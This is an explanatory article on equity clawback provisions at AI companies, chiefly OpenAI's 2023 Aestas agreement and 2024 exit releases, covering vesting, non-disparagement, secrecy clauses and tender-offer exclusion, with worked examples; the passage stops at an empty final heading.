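# Equity clawback terms at AI labs and their effect on staff who leave

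## Vesting, private stock and exit agreements

Equity clawback terms are contract provisions that let a company take back stock an employee has already earned, or payments made on that stock. Private AI companies pay heavily in stock that employees cannot freely sell, so these terms can leave a large part of a person's wealth at the company's discretion. The terms became a public issue in May 2024. Until then, OpenAI's documents let it cancel the earned stock of departing employees who did not sign a release, and the release barred signers from criticising the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's stock in this way and would not do so.

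Start-ups in every industry use stock pay, exit agreements and limits on resale. These terms matter more at AI labs because former employees are among the few people outside a lab who know how it tests and secures its systems. If their wealth depends on their silence, or on the company's goodwill, the public may learn less about this work.

### Why AI companies pay in stock

Stock lets a company bid for scarce staff without spending cash that it needs for computing. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives that figure as the 2025 average across roughly 4,000 employees. It is about six times what Google paid per employee around the time of its stock-market listing, after adjusting for inflation, and the total was about 46% of OpenAI's revenue for the year. A few senior researchers probably raise the average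 well above what a typical employee receives. Still, for many staff the stock must be worth several years of salary.

Stock also gives people a reason to stay. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all recruit from the same small pool of people, and Fore thinks OpenAI is generous with stock mainly to keep its staff from leaving for those companies.

### Vesting and the cliff

Employees earn a stock grant over time, a process called vesting, and normally lose any unvested part when they leave. The usual American schedule runs for four years and begins with a cliff, a period (traditionally twelve months) during which nothing vests. A quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest typically follows in monthly or quarterly instalments.

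Take a grant of 4,000 units on that schedule, with monthly vesting after the cliff. An employee who leaves after eleven months takes nothing. One who leaves after twelve months takes 1,000 units. After that, each month adds 1/48 of the grant, a little over 83 units, so an employee who leaves after 30 months has vested

4,000 × 30/48 = 2,500 units,

or 62.5% of the grant, and loses the other 1,500.

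Start-ups have used the vesting cliff to retain new hires for decades, as Walker (2025) noted in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, written for Carta, a firm that administers equity for private companies. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop the requirement. According to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, the stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first stock vested. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change. Walker gives a more commercial explanation, that missing a good hire now costs OpenAI more than having someone leave after six months with a considerable sum. The change means that staff who leave early forfeit less stock, but it does not protect stock that has already vested.

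### Shares, options, restricted stock units and profit units

A share is a piece of ownership in the company. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so the holder must pay before owning the share. If the set price is $30 and the share is now worth $100, exercising the option gains the holder $70 before tax. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once conditions are met, and the employee pays nothing for it. Private companies often make a listing or a sale of the company one of the conditions, because otherwise the employee could owe tax on a share that has no market.

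For years OpenAI used none of these. Its employees received profit participation units (PPUs), each a claim on a share of the company's future profits. Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity* describes how they worked in 2024. The units vested evenly over four years, and employees did not have to buy them. When OpenAI made a job offer, it valued the units at the price outside investors had most recently paid employees for theirs. If the company made no profit, a unit would have had value only to a buyer who expected profits later. That made OpenAI's staff unusually dependent on organised sales, which set the value of their units and turned them into cash.

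Every clause at issue in the 2024 dispute concerned OpenAI's PPUs. The company announced a new corporate structure on October 28, 2025, and according to its *Our structure*, all holders now own the same type of traditional stock instead. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for employees, still lists PPUs as a peculiarity of the company's equity. It contrasts their usual treatment as capital gains with that of the newer RSUs, whose value may count as ordinary income when the holder gets the chance to sell.

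### Why private stock is hard to sell

Employees of a private company own their vested stock but cannot freely sell it, partly because of securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, treats stock from employee plans as restricted. According to the SEC's investor guide *Rule 144* (2013), an ordinary holder must first keep the stock for one year if the company does not file public accounts. The holder also needs the company's cooperation, because restricted stock almost always carries a legend, a printed notice that the owner may not resell it in the public market without registration or an exemption. Only the company's transfer agent can remove the legend, and the agent needs the company's consent to do so. The SEC does not intervene in disputes between the holder and the company over removal.

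Contracts add a tighter limit, the transfer restriction, which forbids holders to sell, pledge or give away stock unless the company agrees. OpenAI (2025) said in a public notice in July that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The restriction covers pledges, so employees also need consent to borrow against their stock. OpenAI also warned against workarounds that some firms were marketing, such as vehicles that hold OpenAI stock and sell interests in themselves, or "forward" contracts that promise the stock's value at a later date.

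The remaining way to sell is a tender offer, which the company organises and whose terms it largely controls. Fortune (2024) described one in which SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. About 400 current and former employees stood to benefit, and only equity issued more than two years earlier qualified. (Fortune called the securities restricted stock units, though OpenAI was still granting PPUs that year.) Sometimes the company buys the shares. HR Grapevine (2024) reported that SpaceX held such buybacks about twice a year while it was private. An employee who misses a sale, or whom the company excludes, has to wait for the next one without knowing its date or price.

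A stock-market listing ends this dependence, though not at once. Existing holders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after the company lists. The banks running the listing want one because a rush of insider selling could push the price down, and because new investors may take early selling as a sign that insiders lack confidence. Cooley (2025), a law firm that advises technology companies, put the traditional period at 180 days and described a recent loosening, partly to let employees sell sooner. For example, Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported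 that OpenAI was still private in December 2026, with a listing expected in 2027.

### What a departing employee signs

An employee who leaves an American company will often receive a separation agreement. It can combine several promises that do quite different things.

Someone who signs a general release gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims over unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. The release does not by itself stop them from talking. A confidentiality clause bars the signer from disclosing trade secrets, internal documents or whatever else the clause covers, which in some agreements includes the agreement itself. Most technology workers accept such a clause on their first day, and it continues after they leave.

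A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticize the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. For example, if a lab publishes a safety report on a new model and a former employee thinks the tests were poor, a confidentiality clause alone would let them say so, as long as the argument relies only on what the lab has published, but a non-disparagement clause would not. This clause matters most to anyone who wants to know what former staff think of a lab.

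Employers usually pay for these promises with something new, typically severance money. An employee who would rather keep the right to sue or criticise can turn the money down and be no worse off than before. But if the company offers no new money and instead threatens stock the employee has already earned, refusing puts that stock at risk. The longer someone has worked there, the more they are likely to stand to lose.

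### Five things called a clawback

People use "clawback" loosely, and arguments about AI companies' contracts often go wrong because two speakers mean different things by it.

In its mildest sense, "clawback" means the loss of unvested equity when an employee leaves. Nearly every start-up grant works this way, and employees expect it. The word is a misnomer here because the company takes back nothing the person had earned.

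When a company cancels vested equity, it reduces units the employee has already earned to zero and pays nothing for them. OpenAI's 2023 agreement allowed the company to do this.

A repurchase right lets the company buy back vested equity at a price set in the contract, whether or not the holder wants to sell. According to TechCrunch, SpaceX, when it was a private company, could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, whatever the reason for leaving. The harshness of such a right depends almost entirely on the price. A buyback at full market value ends the holder's investment but pays them what it is worth, while a buyback at a token price is close to cancelling the equity.

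A company can also let people keep their equity but exclude them from sales. SpaceX reserved the right to bar current and former staff from tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for violating written policies, among other reasons. A former employee told TechCrunch that staff often did not know of the dishonesty condition when they signed up. Where tender offers are the only practical way to sell, exclusion can for years have much the same effect as taking the equity away.

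The remaining use comes from securities regulation. Under Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in October 2022, American stock exchanges must require listed companies to recover certain pay from executive officers after an accounting restatement, which corrects materially wrong accounts. According to *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, an SEC staff guide to the rule, the company must recover the difference between what the officer received and what the officer would have received on the corrected figures. The amount is calculated before tax and covers the three completed financial years before the restatement became necessary. The company may not compensate the officer for the loss, and a company without a compliant policy faces removal from the exchange. The rule protects shareholders from overpaying executives, and recovery does not depend on whether an employee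 leaves, signs a release or criticises the company.

The controversy at AI labs is about companies cancelling vested equity and, almost as much, about their excluding people from share sales. From here on, "clawback" has the narrower meaning of taking back equity that has already vested, or payments made on it. Exclusion from sales is not a clawback in this sense, but it is related because a company can use it to put pressure on the same people.

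### What each would cost one employee

The employee in the earlier example left after 30 months with 2,500 vested and 1,500 unvested units. At an assumed $100 a unit, the whole grant would have been worth $400,000. The table ignores tax and assumes a fixed repurchase price of $10.

| Use of "clawback" | What happens | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of unvested equity | 1,500 units lapse | $150,000 |
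| Cancellation of vested equity | 2,500 units go to zero without payment | $250,000 |
| Repurchase at a fixed price | The company pays $25,000 for 2,500 units | $225,000 |
| Exclusion from sales | The employee keeps 2,500 units but cannot sell them | No units lost; up to $250,000 in cash out of reach |
| Recovery of executive pay under Rule 10D-1 | Nothing | $0 |

The employee loses the unvested $150,000 by leaving at that point, on good terms or bad, so the company can't use it to influence what they do afterwards. If the company can cancel the vested $250,000, it has something to bargain with on the day of departure, and cancelling it would leave the employee with nothing from two and a half years of stock pay.

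The repurchase figure depends on the assumed price. If the contract fixed the price at $100, the employee would lose nothing on the day of the repurchase but would miss any later rise. If the units later rose to $200, the missed gain would be another $250,000.

Rule 10D-1 does not apply to this person because the employer is private and the person is not an executive officer. The rule also covers only pay that depends on financial results, whereas these units vest with time. If an executive of a listed company received 1,000 shares for hitting a revenue target, and corrected accounts would have justified only 600, the executive would have to give back 400 shares, or $40,000 at the same price.

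Exclusion is the hardest of the five to value. If the units fall to $40 before the next chance to sell, the excluded employee is $150,000 worse off than a colleague who sold everything at $100. If the units rise to $200, the excluded employee is $250,000 better off. An employee deciding whether to sign cannot know which will happen, and one with a mortgage to pay or a tax bill due may not be able to wait for the next chance to sell.

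## The 2023 OpenAI agreement that allowed vested units to be cancelled

OpenAI's power to cancel vested units came from the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a Delaware holding company. The agreement, dated April 10, 2023, and signed by Altman, binds the company's owners, known as members, and sets out what they own and how they can lose it. Another OpenAI company, OpenAI GP, managed Aestas, so OpenAI in effect made any choice that a clause left to "the Company".

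Staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which owned a matching interest in Aestas, LLC. The main clauses applied on a "look through" basis, so each employee faced the same rules as a direct member. If Aestas, LLC removed one employee, the management company gave up only that employee's portion.

Most of the agreement is not public. The news site Vox obtained documents from former employees and published some of them in May 2024. The public part is essentially Section 7, on transfers and withdrawals, which takes up about nine pages of a contract with at least ten sections. The definitions of "Cause" and "Fair Market Value" are missing, and both affect how much a person could lose. The management company's own agreement and the Unit Grant Agreements, under which staff received their units, are also missing. OpenAI (2024) cited section 4 of the Unit Grant Agreements in its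 standard letter to people who resigned as the reason they had to sign a release, so those agreements may have been stricter or more lenient than Section 7.

### Who could hold or sell units

Clause 7.2(a) barred members from transferring any part of their interest, directly or indirectly, without the company's prior consent. It covered the economic value of the units as well as the units themselves, so an employee could not keep the units and privately sell the right to their profits.

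Clause 7.1(c) went further and prohibited some transfers regardless of what the parties wanted. It blocked any transfer that would force the company to register its interests as public securities or take it above 2,000 holders of record, the level at which a private company may have to start filing public accounts. It also blocked transfers that would turn the company into a publicly traded partnership, which American law usually taxes as a corporation, or bring it under the rules for pension-plan assets. Any transfer that broke the clause was void from the start.

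### How a leaver became an "assignee"

Someone who resigned from OpenAI did not automatically stop being a member of Aestas. Clause 7.3(a) in fact forbade members to withdraw without consent. Clause 7.3(b) let the company require a member to withdraw, in whole or in part, on any of six grounds:

1. Neither the member nor the member's family affiliates still worked for OpenAI.
2. The company decided in good faith that the person's full membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests or its affiliates' interests, or "Cause" existed.
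3. The member had used or disclosed information in breach of clause 6.9.
4. The membership would break the law, bring in the pension-plan rules or create serious legal or tax burdens.
5. The member had joined in breach of the transfer rules, or had breached certain representations to the company.
6. More than ten people had a stake in the member's holding, unless the company had agreed to a higher number.

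Under Ground 4, the company first had to consult the member and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, though it did not have to allow more than 30 days. The other grounds did not require this.

Ground 1 covered almost everyone who left. In practice OpenAI used its exit letter to complete the step: the letter "deems" the person a withdrawn member as of their last day at work. (Clause 7.3(c) separately treated a member as withdrawn on "Bankruptcy, Dissolution or Termination". The last word, next to "Dissolution", probably refers to a trust or company that ceases to exist. If it had covered the end of a job, OpenAI would hardly have needed to deem anything.)

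Under clause 7.4, a member who withdrew became an assignee, someone who keeps an economic interest in a company without being a member. The company did not have to buy the leaver out or pay anything on departure. The leaver could still receive distributions, which are payments to the company's owners, but lost any vote and any right to see the books. Under clause 7.8(d), an assignee could pay an accounting firm to review the company's financial statements once a year, but the firm could tell the assignee only whether they had received the correct distributions.

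Assignees still had to follow clause 6.9 on the use and disclosure of information, and to return distributions whenever the agreement required it.

### Vesting and the 60-day release

Clause 7.5(b) set the usual four-year schedule with a twelve-month cliff, and the unvested units lapsed automatically when a member withdrew.

Clause 7.5(c) gave leavers 60 days from withdrawal to sign and deliver a general release of claims. Otherwise their vested units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". That wording gave the company no discretion, so it would have had to waive the clause to let a non-signer keep their units. If a member died or became permanently incapacitated, the estate or legal representative had the same 60 days to sign, or the family would lose the units.

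The release was limited to claims against Aestas, LLC and its other members, on matters relating to that company up to the date of withdrawal. It could not take away a departing employee's right to indemnification (having the company cover certain legal costs and liabilities), or to distributions that the company had failed to pay through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so employees who accepted units in 2023 were agreeing to sign a document they had not seen, and OpenAI could decide much of what went into it.

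The clause also backdated the cancellation. If the company found that a leaver had failed to deliver a proper release, the agreement treated the 60 days as zero, so the units counted as cancelled from the day of withdrawal. The leaver then had to return any distributions that someone without units would not have received. This most naturally meant distributions paid after the withdrawal date. Earlier ones seem safe, because the person held vested units when the company paid them. The clause set no deadline for the company's finding, so a leaver who had signed a defective document could keep collecting distributions and later have to return them all.

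If the company had distributed property rather than cash, the leaver owed the property's value on the day of distribution. For example, a leaver who had received $10,000 worth of shares in another business, and returned them when they were worth $6,000, would also have to pay $4,000 in cash.

Having to return distributions probably mattered less than losing the units. The agreement's cover page carried a warning that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all of its cash flow. Most of the units' value lay in what a buyer would pay for them.

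### Cancellation at the company's discretion

Clause 7.5(d) let the company cancel the units of people removed under grounds 2, 5 or 6, whether or not they had signed a release. The company could use the clause at its "sole and absolute discretion".

Under 7.5(c) the cancellation was backdated to the withdrawal, but under 7.5(d) it was backdated to the act or omission that led to the removal, which could be well before the person left. If the company decided in 2024 that something an employee did in 2022 justified removal, the cancellation would run from 2022, and the employee would have to repay the distributions received since then.

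Ground 3, misuse of information, is not on the list, so a leak was a reason to remove a member but did not by itself trigger cancellation. This gave leakers little protection, because the company could still cancel their units under ground 2 if it decided in good faith that their membership was materially adverse to its interests. It did not need a finding by a court or arbitrator first.

The published text is less clear on whether OpenAI could use 7.5(d) against someone who had already left. Anyone OpenAI had treated as withdrawn on ground 1 was an assignee, with no membership left to remove. However, under clause 7.8(f), assignees counted as members where necessary to give effect to their obligations, and OpenAI might have argued that this allowed a second removal on ground 2.

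### Redemption and tender offers

Clause 7.8(g) let the company redeem any assignee's interest, or make the holder sell it, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to fair market value. The company did not need to show misconduct, and it kept this right even if the holder had signed a release. Staff who left had no matching right to make the company buy their interest, because clause 7.4 did not entitle them to any payment.

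Former staff worried most about the price at which OpenAI could buy back their units. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that staff had to send the IRS a document with each grant that listed its fair market value as $0. Some asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take their units for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

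I think the $0 reading is weak. A claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes when it is granted and become very valuable later, and a redemption would most naturally use the value on the day of the redemption. The price in a recent tender offer would be an obvious benchmark. But the definition is not public, and an assignee who could not see the accounts would have had trouble disputing the company's figure.

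Even if the company paid a fair price, it could redeem a former employee's units shortly before a funding round that it expected to raise their value, and the employee would miss the gain.

Under clause 7.9, fully vested units "may be eligible" for sale through tender offers, and the manager decided the timing, price, number of units and which holders could take part. The clause did not limit the reasons for excluding a holder. Because clause 7.2(a) blocked private sales, a former employee could turn units into cash only if OpenAI invited them to a tender offer, approved some other sale or redeemed the units.

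### One employee, three outcomes

The employee in the earlier example had 4,000 units and left after 30 months with 2,500 vested. At $210, the price in the 2024 SoftBank tender offer, the vested units are worth $525,000. Suppose also that the company pays a distribution of $4 per vested unit in month 24, when 2,000 units have vested, and another 30 days after the employee leaves. The payments come to $8,000 and $10,000. (Both distributions are invented, to show how the repayment rule works.)

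In every case the 1,500 unvested units lapse, at a cost of $315,000. The outcomes differ in what happens to the rest:

| Outcome | Vested units left | Distributions to return | Loss compared with signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the release within 60 days | 2,500, worth $525,000 | None | $0 |
| Does not sign | 0 | $10,000 | $535,000 |
| Company removes the employee on ground 2, citing an act in month 20, and applies 7.5(d) | 0 | $18,000 | $543,000 |

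An employee who doesn't sign keeps the $8,000 from month 24, because the cancellation takes effect only when they leave. An employee removed under 7.5(d) has to return that money too, because the cancellation takes effect from month 20.

The clauses are less clear about units sold before a cancellation. If the employee had sold 500 units in a tender offer in month 22, the $105,000 would have come from the buyer, and it is not clear that a sale price counts as a "distribution". Under clause 7.5(d), the units would still count as cancelled from month 20, before the sale. A lawyer would want to read the rest of the agreement before advising on this.

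The employee who signed still became an assignee, holding $525,000 in units with no right to sell them and no way to stop a redemption. If the company had redeemed the units at $210 each, the employee would have received the full $525,000. HR Grapevine reported that staff sold units for about $430 each in October 2025. At that price, assuming no split in between, the same units would have sold for $1,075,000, so the employee would have missed $550,000 in gains.

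### Where press summaries and the text differ

Most public discussion of the agreement relied on summaries, some of which were broader than the clauses. Vox wrote that any employee whom the company terminated could have their vested equity reduced to zero at the company's sole discretion. Clause 7.5(d) applied only to removal from Aestas, which is different from dismissal by OpenAI, and only on grounds 2, 5 and 6. An engineer who was laid off would have fallen under ground 1 and could have kept the units by signing the release.

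In practice, though, Vox's summary was more accurate than this correction suggests, because OpenAI chose which ground to use and ground 2 was loose enough to fit many dismissals. Ground 2 could also apply to people who had resigned or still worked at OpenAI, whom Vox's summary leaves out.

The clauses are also often described as a penalty for criticising OpenAI. Vox's first report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that people could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign the exit document or violated it. Clause 7.5(c) supports the claim about declining to sign. The claim about violations is based on paragraph 11 of the release that OpenAI sent to departing staff, which let OpenAI recover equity if it established a breach. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, went further in a letter to Altman, saying that departing employees "would" lose their vested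 equity if they criticised the company. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI first had to prove the breach and could then choose whether to pursue the equity.

Section 7 does not mention disparagement, and the release in 7.5(c) is a release of claims. OpenAI could have argued that its power to approve the "form and substance" of the release let it add a non-disparagement promise. I think the phrase lets the company settle the wording of a release, but not turn it into a different contract. The three limits on the release all concern legal rights and claims, which fits this reading. The Unit Grant Agreements might say otherwise.

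The agreement put staff's vested units at risk, and the exit papers added the demand for silence. An employee who read all of Section 7 when joining would have learned that leaving required a release, but would have found nothing about criticism.

### What the clauses were for

A private company has good reasons to control who owns it, and much of Section 7 follows from them. The consent rule in 7.2(a) and the bans in 7.1(c) kept the company within securities, tax and pension law. Ground 6 served a similar purpose, because some securities exemptions count the people behind a holder as well as the holder. An employee who sold interests in their units to a dozen friends could therefore have caused the company legal trouble.

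Redemption at fair market value also has an ordinary use, since a company may not want hundreds of former staff, some of them at competitors, among its owners indefinitely. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they repurchase their equity. The unusual part of 7.8(g) was that it set no time limit and, at least in the published pages, required no independent valuation.

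Cancellation is much harder to justify on these grounds. If a company is close to 2,000 holders, paying one leaver $525,000 for their units removes a holder just as well as paying them nothing. The same is true if the company is worried about a former employee holding units while working at a rival. Cancelling the units instead of buying them back gives the company no more control over who owns it, and only saves money.

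Grounds 5 and 6 are a partial exception. Some threat of loss may be necessary to deter secret resales, because an employee who risked only a buyout at full value might resell anyway. Even so, cancelling the whole holding as of the date of the breach is a severe penalty for someone who sold too many pieces of a small part of it.

Employers also have a real interest in releases, because they want to know that a departing employee will not sue. OpenAI could argue that its staff accepted the condition along with the units, so the units were not fully theirs until they signed a release. But the agreement itself described the units as vested, and staff had already earned them through their work. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". She and Brayley don't really disagree, since he was talking about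 repurchases and resales and she was talking about cancellation.

Clause 7.9 is somewhere in between. Someone has to set the size and price of a tender offer, and a company may have to leave out some sellers when there are too few buyers, but it does not need unlimited power to choose the sellers.

### Whether the clauses survived the 2025 restructuring

Before it replaced the units, OpenAI committed not to use some of these powers. In a May 2024 memo seen by CNBC, it told current and former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not people had signed. The next month, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it said it would not enforce any provision that forced redemption at fair market value, which includes 7.8(g), and would revise its documents to match.

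OpenAI did not make an equally general promise about 7.9. In July 2024 a group of senators asked, in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, whether the company would remove other provisions that it could use against staff who raised concerns, such as its power to keep people out of tender offers. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity and had updated its documents accordingly, but it did not answer the question about tender offers. It had changed its sale rules the month before, but it could reverse that policy more easily than it could change a contract.

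The Aestas companies still existed at least several months after these promises. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in court that April, listed both among the defendants in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In May, Altman said the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", as Thurrott's *Open AI Steps Back from the For-Profit Cliff* reported. On October 28, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the change was complete. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

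Section 7 probably did not survive in its old form when OpenAI became a corporation whose owners hold ordinary stock. It cancelled units, emptied capital accounts and turned members into assignees, and such a corporation has none of these. But a corporation can write similar terms into its stock plan, its bylaws or the agreement that comes with each grant. It can restrict transfers, keep a right to repurchase stock, or make people forfeit vested stock for misconduct. So former staff cannot tell from the new structure alone whether OpenAI dropped the old powers or kept some of them.

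The terms of the new stock do not appear to be public. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a prospectus. Companies normally have to publish their prospectus, charter and main equity plans before listing in the United States. If OpenAI lists in 2027, those documents should show whether it can still take back vested stock, and on what grounds.

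## OpenAI's exit papers and why staff did not see the terms coming

The 2023 agreement required departing employees to sign a release but did not include its text. They saw the text only when they resigned and OpenAI sent them a letter confirming the resignation and a contract headed "General Release". Vox published three versions of these exit papers in May 2024, so departing employees may not all have signed the same wording.

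### The resignation letter

Most of OpenAI's 2024 letter is routine, covering final pay, expense claims, health insurance and the return of laptops and key cards. In a few lines in the middle, OpenAI told the employee that their units would stop vesting on the last day of work and cited the agreements behind the units. Under section 4 of the Unit Grant Agreements, anyone with vested units had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. OpenAI would provide that agreement "if applicable".

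The letter does not mention criticism, secrecy or a shorter deadline. An employee who read every line would have expected to give up only the right to sue.

Jason Kwon acknowledged the letter for OpenAI GP as general counsel. After the terms became public, he told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. That timing is possible if he signed a template without reading it, but the condition appears in one plain sentence above his name.

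### What OpenAI offered and what it got

Contract law generally requires each side to give something, called consideration, in return for the other's promises. In paragraph 1a of the General Release, OpenAI offered no severance money and promised only that the employee would keep the units that had already vested. Under paragraph 2, this was the entire consideration, and the employee had no right to any other OpenAI equity.

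The employee in the earlier example had 2,500 vested units, worth $525,000 at $210 each. If OpenAI had offered an ordinary severance deal of $50,000, the employee would have had $575,000 after signing or $525,000 after refusing. Under the exit papers, signing only let the employee keep the $525,000 they believed they already owned, and refusing put all of it at risk.

In return, the employee gave up nearly every legal claim against OpenAI, its officers, investors and affiliates. Paragraph 6 lists discrimination, retaliation, defamation and whistleblowing claims, among many others, for anything that happened up to the date of the agreement. An employee who believed OpenAI had pushed them out for raising a safety concern could no longer sue over it. In paragraph 7, the employee also waived a California protection that normally keeps a general release from covering claims the signer did not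 know about. The release left out claims that the law does not let anyone waive, such as unemployment insurance. OpenAI did not release any claims against the employee.

This went well beyond the release that the 2023 agreement described:

| | Release described in clause 7.5(c) | General Release that OpenAI sent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims given up | Claims against Aestas, LLC and its other members, on matters relating to that company | Almost all claims against OpenAI and the people and companies connected with it, including claims about the job |
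| Criticism | No restriction | No disparaging statements |
| Secrecy | No restriction | Terms confidential "now and forever" |
| Time to sign | 60 days from withdrawal | Seven days |
| Later breach | No penalty | OpenAI may recover the units |

### The promise not to criticise

In paragraph 14 the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. Defamation law already covers false and damaging claims, but "disparaging" and "derogatory" also cover true criticism. The promise protected everyone covered by the release, so criticizing an executive or an investor could break it. It had no end date, and OpenAI made no matching promise to the employee.

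The paragraph covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, warned that a former employee might break the agreement by telling a friend that a public OpenAI research paper was poor. But this wording probably allows that opinion in a private chat, though not in a newspaper or a widely read post.

Few people would want to test where the line fell. Paragraph 20 sent any dispute to a private arbitrator in San Francisco and normally required the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. Arbitration usually happens out of public view, so other leavers would have learned little from one person's case.

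Paragraph 14 also exempted some speech. Employees could still exercise any rights they could not legally waive under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who act together over their working conditions. They could also comply with the law and with orders from courts and government agencies, though they had to notify OpenAI promptly of any such order. Paragraph 5 preserved their right to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information, but they gave up any money that might result.

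Reporting to an agency is different from telling a journalist or the public. Someone who thought OpenAI was testing its models too little could report a breach of the law, but poor testing often breaks no law that an agency enforces.

### Secrecy about the agreement itself

Under paragraph 10, the employee had to keep the terms of the release confidential forever. They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or domestic partner, their parents and their children, but not a sibling, a friend or a former colleague. If a permitted person passed the terms on, the employee was liable. The paragraph allowed disclosures that the law required, and it did not stop anyone except the person accused from talking about sexual harassment or abuse.

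According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Paragraph 10 is slightly narrower, because it protects the "terms and monetary settlement amount", so a former employee could arguably have admitted to signing an agreement. But admitting that it included a non-disparagement clause would have disclosed a term, and the public most needed to know about that clause to interpret former employees' silence.

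### How OpenAI could take the units back

Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established a breach of the agreement, it could recover any payment it had made under the agreement, expressly including equity, plus its legal fees. The vested units were the only payment, so an employee who signed to keep them could lose them all by breaking any of these promises.

The paragraph applied to any breach, so an employee could in principle lose as much for telling a former colleague about the secrecy clause as for attacking the company on television. The penalty also grew with OpenAI's value, because OpenAI could recover the units themselves. If the clause had still applied, an employee who still held all their units would have risked about twice as much by giving a critical interview at the October 2025 price as at $210 a unit. The paragraph doesn't make clear what would happen if the employee had already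 sold some of them.

Paragraph 11 also refers to "non-competition" obligations in the agreement, although the form contains no promise not to compete. The reference looks like a leftover from another template. Two other paragraphs are "intentionally left blank", which fits that explanation.

### Sixty days and seven days

The contract gave departing employees 60 days from withdrawal to deliver a release. Under paragraph 24, the form became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. The paragraph doesn't give a starting date, but the natural reading is that the seven days ran from the day the employee received the form.

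Suppose an employee's last day is March 1 and OpenAI sends the release that afternoon. The form expires after March 8, but the contract gives the employee until April 30 to save the units by signing a release. For the remaining 53 days, the employee has no valid form to sign. They could ask OpenAI for another copy or write their own release of claims against Aestas. Their own release would fit the words of the clause, but it had to be acceptable to the company, so OpenAI could have rejected it. The seven-day limit was therefore effective mainly because OpenAI controlled the form.

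The mismatch could be worse for someone who gave notice, because their seven days could run out before the 60 days had begun. Under paragraph 24, the agreement took effect on the later of the signing date and the last day of work, so OpenAI evidently expected some people to sign while they still worked there.

Companies ordinarily put an expiry date on an offer because they want the papers back promptly. OpenAI could always issue new papers, and at least one man who declined the first set received another. But nothing in the letter or the form indicated that an employee who missed the seven-day deadline could still get new ones. An employee with both documents would reasonably have treated the shorter deadline as the real one.

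### What happened to people who hesitated

Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, along with emails between departing employees and the company. One employee asked for another week to review the documents, and a representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks. The representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book".

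Neither reply mentioned the 60 days. The second reply was accurate about the contract, but it tied the units to the whole form, whereas the contract tied them to a release of claims. A later OpenAI memo confirms that this happened more widely. According to CNBC, the company told former staff that they "may have been informed" that they needed to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units.

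Most departing staff signed, according to Vox. After one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach. The new papers warned him that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other chances to sell that OpenAI might arrange as a private company. He described this to Vox as part of a "legal retaliation toolbox".

Under this version the man would keep his units but be unable to turn them into cash. OpenAI had a stronger basis for this threat, because clause 7.9 let it choose who could take part in tender offers, whereas clause 7.5(c) did not mention criticism. The new papers cited "company policy" for the requirement to sign. The threat had no 60-day limit and would have lasted until OpenAI listed its shares. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could also have carried out the threat and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's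 vested equity.

When Vox asked about the tactic, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply covered people who join competitors but did not address what would happen to people who refuse to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

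### Why the terms surprised people

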